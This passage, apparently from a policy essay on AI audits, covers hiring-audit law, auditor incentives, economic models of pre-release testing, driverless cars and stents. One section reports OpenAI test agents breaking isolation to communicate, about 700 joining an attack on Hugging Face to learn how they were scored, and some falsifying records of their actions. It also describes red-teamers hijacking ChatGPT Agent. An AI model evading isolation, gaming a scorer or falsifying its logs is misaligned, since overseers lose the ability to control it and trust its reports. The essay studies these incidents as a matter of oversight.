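In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 audits, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386, since one audit can report many ratios and is counted here if any of them is low. So the audits did report differences between groups.

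In 83% of the audits, the data lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several they lacked it for well over half. Suppose that an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 40 of the 100 applicants it knows to be Black, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Now suppose there are another 50 applicants whose race the employer never recorded. If all 50 were Black, the ratio would be 0.53 if none of them were selected and 1.2 if all of them were.

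Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share fell to 28%.

An employer without enough records may use "test data", and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so impact ratios calculated from them can't measure how the program treats real applicants. Another auditor's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

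An audit can be misleading even when its records are complete. For programs that score applicants, the city's formula compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often interview only the highest scorers. Suppose 50% of men and 48% of women score above the median, while 6% of men and 3% of women score high enough for an interview. The audit's ratio will be 0.96, although women are half as likely as men to get an interview.

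Pooled audits make it cheaper for small employers to comply with the law, but they add to this problem. When a report combines several employers' data, readers often can't tell how much came from the employer that posted it. An employer that shared an audit but set an unusually high cut-off score might learn little about its own hiring.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners, who described similar problems. Software vendors were reluctant to hand over data, and confidentiality agreements sometimes prevented employers from sharing it. One auditor said it would be easy to choose records that gave excellent results, though no auditor admitted doing so. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half of them were women.

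The interviews also contain some evidence of benefits. Some clients who had denied that their software could be biased came to accept that it could, and several auditors said the law got companies thinking about their use of AI more generally. But the law doesn't require anyone to fix the problems an audit finds. The employer must pay for the audit, while the vendor controls the software, so an employer that wants a fairer program has to persuade the vendor to change it or find another one.

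### What the city enforced

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff tested its 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

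That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. If all 17 were real, the department had missed more than nine in ten. The 32 companies came from researchers' and civil-liberties campaigners' lists of employers with published audits, so neither review could find employers that had illegally published nothing.

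The department said that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, also conclude that violations often go unseen unless someone looks for them. Rejected applicants usually don't know whether a program scored their applications.

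Even without much enforcement, the law led some employers to stop using hiring software altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Another employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants gained depends on how these employers chose people instead. Managers who read résumés can also discriminate, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for managers' decisions.

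No study has shown that Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, and the published reports could not show it because employers with bad results can stay out of the sample. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. Connecticut has borrowed from Local Law 144 but left out the audits. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants and employees about the software they use, and courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, as Cunningham and Witt explain.

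A stricter and better enforced hiring audit law could prevent more harm than New York City's, though it would probably cost more too. The city's rules didn't require good data, a minimum score or fixes for the problems audits found, and the city rarely checked the reports.

### An experiment with auditors' pay

The best evidence on how incentives affect auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about $800. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

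Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 factories that seemed to need an audit in two industrial regions and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half. In that half:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
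- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors received higher pay.

In 29% of cases under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that a factory met the pollution limit. A suspicious number of their readings were just below the limit. The new rules reduced false passes by 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

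The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a median factory to about the 42nd percentile. This is a modest improvement, but very few studies of audits measure the harm itself.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. The factories also had a strong reason to respond to accurate reports, because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity, and it reserved the harshest penalties for those far above the limit. Accurate reports might have changed much less in New York City, where an employer may keep using a program with a very low impact ratio.

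Some AI audits would be easier to check than others. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring program's impact ratio from the original records, and would quickly spot random scores. Finding out whether a frontier model will help someone build a weapon depends much more on the tester's skill. If one team fails to get the model to help and another succeeds, the first may have been dishonest or just less inventive.

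### Rewards that make auditors worse

*Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) explains why paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch can fail. In the paper's model, auditors decide whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see that decision before choosing whether to be careful.

Suppose good tests cost an auditor $100,000 more than poor ones, and the government offers a $120,000 bounty for catching an unsafe company. A company that knows it faces a good auditor behaves safely, so the auditor earns no bounty and loses the extra $100,000. A poor auditor catches nobody either, but hasn't spent the money. Auditors gradually stop investing in good tests, and companies go back to taking risks.

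Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. With the same figures, the good auditor keeps $20,000, while a poor auditor loses the whole $120,000 payment if the company it audits takes risks. This works because, unlike a bounty, it pays auditors for deterrence. However, the government must be able to discover what auditors missed. If nobody reports harmful incidents, the poor auditor keeps the $120,000 and earns more than the good one.

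In the model, if the risk of disaster is low and safety precautions slow companies down a lot, society can be better off when companies skip some of them. Strong auditing then reduces welfare by making companies too cautious. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation, and warn that governments will have to set the payments before they know how dangerous the technology is.

Companies may also respond to audits by making their systems harder to inspect. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) models a company that chooses how easy its algorithm is to understand. An understandable algorithm helps the company find and fix its own mistakes, but it may help the regulator find them too.

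Suppose the regulator audits every company and fines it $1 million for any misconduct it finds. With an understandable algorithm, the chance of misconduct is 10% and an audit detects it 90% of the time, so the company expects to pay $90,000. With an opaque algorithm, the chance of misconduct is 20% but an audit detects it only 30% of the time, so the expected fine falls to $60,000. The company therefore chooses the opaque algorithm, which raises the chance of undetected misconduct from 1% to 14%.

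In Lambin and Raizonville's model, audits encourage companies to make their algorithms harder to understand only if understanding the algorithm makes the audit much more effective. Otherwise, audits encourage companies to make their algorithms easier to understand, because doing so makes compliance cheaper. Requiring companies to disclose how understandable their algorithms are can help or hurt. A regulator might audit the understandable ones less, because their owners are probably careful, or more, because it expects to find problems. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that where audits would encourage opacity, a government should set a minimum standard of explainability or not audit.

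An auditor may depend on a company even when the company doesn't pay it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no fee for investigating the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure but wouldn't remove it if developers could still choose their auditor.

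### Audits that led to repairs

No law required *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the best-known AI audits. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers named the companies, and all three released new versions within seven months.

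Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at the three companies in the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for that group. The comparison suggests that naming companies can lead them to fix their programs, although the five companies may have differed in other ways. The test also measured accuracy on only one set of photographs. A more accurate program may do less harm by misjudging people, but it may also be more useful to someone who wants to track them.

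Outside testers have more recently found serious flaws in frontier systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary tests by two government bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on someone's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

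The American testers at first thought an attacker couldn't use the flaws, because other protections stood in the way. Their attack succeeded only after they combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI agent. An auditor using a checklist to examine each protection separately could easily have missed this attack.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, and access to the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI made fixes and let them test again. By the end, finding a general way around the safeguards took so many suspicious attempts that OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary attackers before they found one. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially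 stronger.

In a separate exercise before ChatGPT Agent's launch, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attempted attacks. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, and engineers used the results to make fixes before release, according to VentureBeat. In 2026 the security company Zenity found that an attacker could set up a hidden agent that carried out emailed instructions. OpenAI fixed the flaw within days, SecurityWeek reported.

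These cases are good evidence that flaws were found and fixed, but none measures how much harm was avoided. Suppose criminals had a 10% chance of discovering a flaw and would have done $50 million of damage with it. Finding it first prevents $5 million of expected damage if nobody else would have caught it, but only $2.5 million if OpenAI's own staff had a 50% chance of fixing it in time. Much of the evidence also comes from OpenAI, which has more reason to publicise flaws it fixed quickly than flaws it left open.

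The tests were also voluntary, and a company that invites testers probably wants them to succeed. A reluctant developer might give an auditor only the access the law requires. But a legal requirement would cover developers that would never have invited testers.

### Harm before release

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to complete as intended. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. At least one of the models involved was internal. If audits were required only before release, an audit of that model could have come too late to prevent the attack, and it might never have happened if OpenAI had not planned to release the model.

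An auditor who checked how OpenAI isolated its agents in the test environment might have done better. The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that was not designed to keep its users apart, and an auditor could have noticed this. Illinois's yearly audit will cover a developer's procedures for managing its internal use of models, so it could in principle include such weaknesses. OpenAI itself noticed the unusual activity internally, while Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it on Hugging Face's systems.

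The agents also made the evidence less reliable. They looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions because they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read them. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated, where the agent had run a different command from the one shown. An auditor who relied on a developer's logs could miss such behaviour even if no one at the company had lied.

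Outside testers can cause incidents. On 28 July, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers during its cybersecurity tests of OpenAI models. It stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The next day, the testing company Irregular reported an incident in its hacking tests. A law that required more testing of dangerous capabilities would create more opportunities for such accidents, and any harm they caused would count against the harm the audits prevented.

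## Is it better to test before release or to learn from use?

A law that requires an audit before release makes everyone wait for a product that may turn out to be harmless. If companies can release first and regulators step in once there is evidence of harm, nobody waits, but some people are harmed while the evidence accumulates. Three economic models of this choice lead to different conclusions, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what society knows and how it learns.

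### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a serious hidden danger. If it does, the danger comes to light at an unpredictable time, in what they call a disaster, and the technology then does damage in every industry that uses it. Some industries can go back to the old technology, but others can't. For example, a school system might discover that AI is harming students' learning only after everyone has come to depend on it.

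Every year without a disaster is mild evidence that there won't be one. In the paper's example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the danger takes 20 years on average to become apparent. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

An industry should switch once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck. That expected cost is

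The expected loss is (chance that the technology is dangerous) × (chance that a danger appears this year, if there is one) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss from being stuck).

In the illustration, an industry has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, so the three chances multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. After 40 quiet years, the product falls to about 0.08%. By then the new technology's lead over the old one has grown, so the gain from switching is larger.

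Suppose the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output, and the new technology lets output grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster. According to the paper's equations, the least dangerous industries should switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43. If the growth advantage is 1.8 points instead, the first industries should switch after about 9 years, but the last should wait about 59. The last should wait longer because a technology that improves faster also does more damage if it turns out to be dangerous, and because waiting a few years gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie in the distant future.

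These dates are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they describe the paper as a first attempt. In the faster case, the new technology's growth rate is close to the model's discount rate, so events many decades away dominate the calculation. The result about faster growth also reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

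Companies in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax would slow them all down, but those with the least to lose would still adopt first, even if they put other people at the greatest risk. A flat audit fee would have the same problem. A regulator can do better than an unregulated market by holding back only the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

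The argument for waiting depends on society learning about the danger equally fast whether everybody or nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity. They consider it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning.

### If use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover a harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit *b* of $1 million in each period. With probability *p* the technology is harmful, and it also does damage *d* of $4 million in each period. A dollar in the second period is worth 90 cents today (δ = 0.9). If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the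 first period equals the share of potential users who adopt it, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm.

If society could learn nothing, it should adopt the technology when *b* exceeds the expected damage *pd*, which means when *p* is below 25%.

Now suppose that use reveals the harm and society can then stop. The expected value of full adoption is

b − pd + δ(1 − p)b.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the benefit in the second period, which society gets only if the technology has proved harmless. The total is positive when

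p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 4.9, or about 39%.

At a 30% chance of harm, for example, society expects to lose $200,000 in the first period. But adoption also serves as an experiment, with a 70% chance of leading to a second-period benefit worth $900,000 today, or $630,000 on average. Adoption is therefore worth $430,000 overall.

If adoption is irreversible, discovering the harm can't help the people who have already adopted, only those who haven't. Suppose a share *x* adopts in the first period and everyone else follows unless the harm has appeared. The expected value is then

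(x + δ)(b − pd) + δp(d − b)x(1 − x).

The second term is the value of learning. With probability *px*, society discovers the harm in time to protect the remaining share, 1 − *x*, from a net loss. The term is zero if nobody adopts, because society learns nothing, and also if everybody adopts, because nobody is left to protect.

Full adoption is best only if the last people to adopt gain at least as much by starting now as society would lose by having them stuck. That requires b − pd ≥ δp(d − b), which gives

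p ≤ b / (d + δ(d − b)) = 1 / 6.7, or about 15%.

At a 20% chance of harm, about 69% of potential users should start and the rest should wait. Above about 29%, even a partial start is expected to do more harm than good.

| | Adopt fully at once | Start with some users | Don't adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society learns nothing | Below 25% | Never | Above 25% |
| Use reveals harm, and society can stop | Below 39% | Never | Above 39% |
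| Use reveals harm, but adopters are stuck | Below 15% | 15% to 29% | Above 29% |

In the January 2024 draft, the formula for the 39% limit has d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61%. The draft also gives 33% as the upper limit for a partial start. Neither 61% nor 33% follows from the model's objective. For instance, reversible adoption loses $550,000 on average at a 50% chance of harm, which is below the 61% limit. Correcting these errors doesn't reverse the argument. The version published in *Economic Policy* (Gans, 2025) also concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

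How much faster depends on how well use reveals harm. If full adoption had only a 50% chance of exposing a harmful technology, the 39% limit would fall to about 30%. The model adds gains and losses together, even though the people harmed in the first period may not be the ones who benefit in the second.

### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

In both of these models, everyone agrees on how likely the technology is to be harmful. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that is more optimistic than society, where the regulator can't observe how much more. The developer can try its system on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

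An invented example shows why taxes fail in this situation. A million potential users would each pay up to $100 per period for a system. Society puts the chance that the system is harmful at 40%, in which case each use does $400 of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is therefore $160 per user, which makes the expected net loss $60 for each person in a trial. The chance that a trial reveals whether the system is harmful is the square root of the share of potential users who take part, so a trial with 25% of them has a 50% chance of success and a trial with all of them is certain to succeed. The first and second periods count equally.

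If a trial shows that the system is harmless, everyone can use it in the second period. A trial with a share *s* of potential users is therefore worth $60 × √*s* − $60 × *s* per potential user. The best size is 25%, which is worth $15 per potential user.

Suppose the law makes the developer pay for all the harm its system does. A developer that shares society's 40% estimate will choose the 25% trial without being required to. But a developer that puts the chance at 30% expects to lose only $20 on each trial user and will release the system to everyone at once, which by society's estimate loses the $15 gain.

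With a tax of $50 per trial user, the optimistic developer would limit its trial to 25% of potential users. But the more cautious developer would include only about 7%, leaving a 27% chance of learning anything. The regulator can't solve this by asking developers what they believe, because an optimistic one would claim to be cautious to avoid the tax.

A cap on the number of users works for both developers. The regulator limits the trial to 25% of potential users, then allows full release if the trial shows that the system is harmless and withdraws it otherwise. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this two-stage rule gives the best outcome in their model, whatever the developer privately believes. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm from the start, the regulator allows full release without a trial.

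The rule is only as good as the regulator's estimate, because the model measures welfare using society's beliefs. If the optimistic developer was right about the 30%, releasing the system to everyone at once would have been worth $50 per potential user, compared with only $30 for the 25% trial. A cap also cannot make a developer that is more pessimistic than society run a larger trial.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about taxes and restrictions. In its model, making developers liable for actual harm outperforms advance restrictions in most scenarios. But the model assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk, so no developer underestimates what it may have to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that liability works when beliefs are the same and the developer can pay. A small company facing $400 million in damages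 would probably go bankrupt and leave most of the harm uncompensated, which strengthens the case for acting in advance.

Guerreiro and colleagues' main evidence of disagreement comes from prominent AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, called such fears overblown. This shows that experts disagree, but not that developers are usually the optimists. Some developers limit releases without being legally required to. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, which gave restricted access to the company's Claude Mythos model before any wider release.

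The model leaves out the fixed cost of running a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues say in a footnote that including it would leave some systems neither tested nor released. With a million potential users, the trial above is worth $15 million to society, so a fixed cost of $200,000 hardly matters. With 10,000 potential users, the trial is worth only $150,000, which is less than the fixed cost. It should then not be run, and the system stays off the market despite a 60% chance of being harmless.

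According to the footnote, the developer and society would disagree about which trials are worth running. The optimistic developer values the same small trial at $300,000 and would still run it. The developer in the model collects the full value of its system from users, but most real companies don't, so an expensive trial, like a fixed audit fee, could instead lead them to abandon a system that society would have wanted to test.

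If a release is irreversible, the regulator's best policy in this model is simply to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. Anything the regulator learned from a trial would come too late to use.

### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

Delay does more harm when the AI would replace something dangerous. If the technology in Gans's example also ended an existing harm of $1 million per period, *b* would double. The limit without learning would then rise from 25% to 50%, and the limit for reversible adoption from 39% to about 66%.

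Driverless cars are the best-measured case. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios:

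| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them. One reason is that self-driving cars improve by driving, so a larger fleet becomes safe sooner. In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the delayed ones go on sale.

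Kalra and Groves did not conclude that a 10% improvement is enough. Kalra thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a crash by a fairly safe car could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

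The driverless cars now in use are safer than those in the early-release scenario, but there are far fewer of them. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The estimated reduction for serious injuries has stayed high as the miles have accumulated. It was 85% in a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and 94% at 220 million miles.

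The 94% reduction at 220 million miles is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 50 expected from human drivers. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be chance. Waymo's record is still too short for a reliable comparison of deaths. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three over Waymo's whole record.

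Waymo does the analysis itself, though it uses crash reports that federal regulators require and publishes the data so that others can check it. It adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. It corrects for unreported human crashes when comparing all injuries but not when comparing serious ones, which probably makes the serious-injury comparison less favourable to its cars. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against a sober taxi driver in a new car. The human figures also exclude freeways, and none of the cities studied gets much snow.

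When its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a law that kept them off the road for six months would have led to about 23 more such crashes. This assumes the passengers would otherwise have travelled in cars with average drivers. If some would have taken the bus or stayed at home, the delay would have led to fewer extra crashes.

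Proving this level of safety before release would have taken a long time. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To be 95% confident of beating that rate, a company would have to drive about 13 million miles without such a crash. A hundred test cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would need more than two and a half years. Showing the same for deaths would take them about 50 years. Simulations and test tracks can shorten the testing, but only for situations that somebody thought to include.

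Some of the problems appeared only in use. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and days later the company filed two safety recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The state said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

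This is close to the reversible case in Gans's model. A danger was found through use before anyone was reported hurt, and the state stopped the freeway driving but let the city service continue. The crash comparison could not have revealed this danger, because its figures for human drivers leave out freeways.

An earlier problem has been harder to fix. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the company said it had finished installing corrective software by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents reported to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo's recall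 filing listed no collisions. But in the model, society stops a harm as soon as it finds it, whereas nearly a year passed between Waymo's software fix and the inquiry into whether it had worked.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that delaying a much safer car leads to more deaths. It is not enough to decide whether to release a car that is only 10% safer, because Waymo's cars were already far safer than that.

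### Reversibility, visibility and what tests can reveal

Whether an audit should come before release depends on whether people could undo the release, whether they would notice any harm, and how much a test could reveal beforehand.

| System | Can society undo the release? | Would people notice the harm? | What can tests reveal beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Mostly, by restricting routes or changing software | Yes, crashes are visible and companies must report them | Common failures, but few rare ones |
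| Hiring program | Yes, for future applicants | Rarely | Differences between groups, if the records are good |
| Frontier model on the developer's own computers | Mostly, by withdrawing access | Often for everyday misuse, but perhaps too late for a disaster | Some dangerous abilities |
| Frontier model that anyone can download | No, because copies remain in use | As above | As above |

In Gans's example, a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and whether to adopt it immediately or test it first depends largely on whether society can later stop using it. If it can, immediate full adoption is worth $920,000. Waiting one period for a free and perfect test is worth only $720,000, because society gives up a period of benefits to avoid a harm it could have stopped anyway. If adoption is irreversible, the best partial start is worth about $434,000, and waiting is better if the test has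 more than a 47% chance of finding the harm.

A hiring program is easy to stop using, but its harm is so hard to see that years of use may not reveal it. An audit is valuable because it can detect that harm, but it doesn't necessarily have to come before adoption. In the same example, an audit with a 60% chance of detecting the harm adds about $324,000 if society adopts the technology immediately and audits it during the first period. Delaying adoption until the audit is finished makes sense only if the chance of harm is above 25%.

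Learning from use works badly for rare disasters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a frontier model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 19%, since even a dangerous model would probably not have caused one in that time. A test that tries to get the model to help with a weapon could reveal far more in a week. If anyone can download the model, the test also has to come before release, because the developer can't take back the copies.

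Tests before release are less useful when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which may discourage students by making their work harder to assess but may give them new ways to learn over time. A short trial could detect the first effect and miss the second, which would delay a useful product. It could also miss the harm from a social media algorithm that seems innocuous for a month but changes how people behave over several years. For systems like these, an audit before release can't replace monitoring afterwards, which regulators already require for medical devices.

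Governments and companies can also make harms easier to notice and systems easier to withdraw. Crash-reporting rules make the failures of driverless cars easier to see. An employer that keeps enough staff to read applications by hand can drop a bad hiring program the day it learns of the problem, while one that has dismissed them may keep using it for months. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, recommends small-scale experiments that find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. But the experiments have to be large enough to reveal the harm, and a harm that affects one user in a million will rarely appear in a trial with a thousand.

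## What has mandatory testing done to welfare in other industries?

Governments have required tests of drugs, medical devices and company accounts for decades, so economists have had time to measure the effects. The most complete study is of coronary stents, mesh tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. It estimates both what patients lose when testing delays or removes a product and what they gain from knowing more about the products that remain. Research on other industries has mostly measured the losses.

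### Coronary stents

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses monthly stent prices and sales from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. In the United States, the FDA usually wanted a large randomised trial showing that a new stent was safe and effective, which cost tens of millions of dollars. In the EU, the maker needed a certificate from a notified body and could usually get one with a smaller, cheaper trial.

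European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it 10 months earlier, or 17 months earlier for the more advanced drug-releasing type. In return, Americans had better evidence. Makers had published a trial for 85% of the stents approved in the United States but for only 20% of those sold only in the EU, and the American trials were nearly five times as large. The extra choice mattered less than the count suggests, because the four-fifths of European products that never reached the United States made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used.

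Many stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran the trials that the FDA required. European doctors could follow the results in journals and at conferences. If they learned something useful from the trials, their use of these stents should have changed in a way that their use of other stents did not. Grennan and Town found that use of the stents in American trials became steadier over time and rose on average, while use of the others did neither. Makers had picked their more promising stents for the American trials, but doctors were about equally unsure of both groups at the start, so that choice alone doesn't explain the difference.

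Grennan and Town then estimated a model in which doctors avoid stents whose quality they are unsure of. Doctors also tend to pick the stents they overrate, so the chosen stent performs worse than expected on average. More testing reduces both problems:

| Testing before sale | Share of examined patients who get a stent | Average shortfall from expectations, per procedure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
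| EU requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| EU requirements plus 6 months of trials | 26.4% | $429 |
| EU requirements plus 12 months | 27.9% | $348 |
| EU requirements plus 24 months | 29.7% | $252 |

These figures hold prices and the range of products fixed. The first row is an extrapolation, because every stent in the data had passed at least the EU's tests.

### How much testing was worth its cost

Longer trials delay each new stent and cost its maker about $1.6 million a month. Grennan and Town accounted for this in two ways, first assuming that makers would launch the same stents later, then that a maker would drop a stent if its expected profits didn't cover the trial. Under both assumptions, the best policy was to require 16 or 17 more months of trials than the EU did. The total gain to patients and makers would be 6.3% under the first assumption and 3.9% under the second. Across all their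 measures, they estimated that the EU could gain 3% to 7%.

They could not statistically distinguish American policy from the best policy. But the margin of error is wide, about eight months either way in the version of the model where makers can leave the market, so somewhat stricter or looser rules might have been better. Town told Knowledge at Wharton that the result surprised them because they had expected the FDA to be too strict.

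The EU also benefited from trials that American law required. If the United States had dropped its extra requirements, welfare from stents in the EU would have fallen by 6.4%. Accounting for this benefit reduces the EU's gain from requiring more trials to between 1.0% and 2.7%, and the lower figure could easily be zero.

Longer trials can benefit patients even when they drive away many products. With 12 extra months of trials, about 76 new stents enter the EU over ten years if makers always stay, but only 32 if they can leave. Patients still gain, because the first stents to disappear are weaker on average and doctors know more about those that remain. This result depends on the costs and on how much the trials reveal. The table uses the version in which makers can leave:

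| Assumption | Best extra trial length | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 16 months | 3.9% |
| Trials cost twice as much | 7 months | 2.4% |
| Trials cost five times as much | None | 0% |
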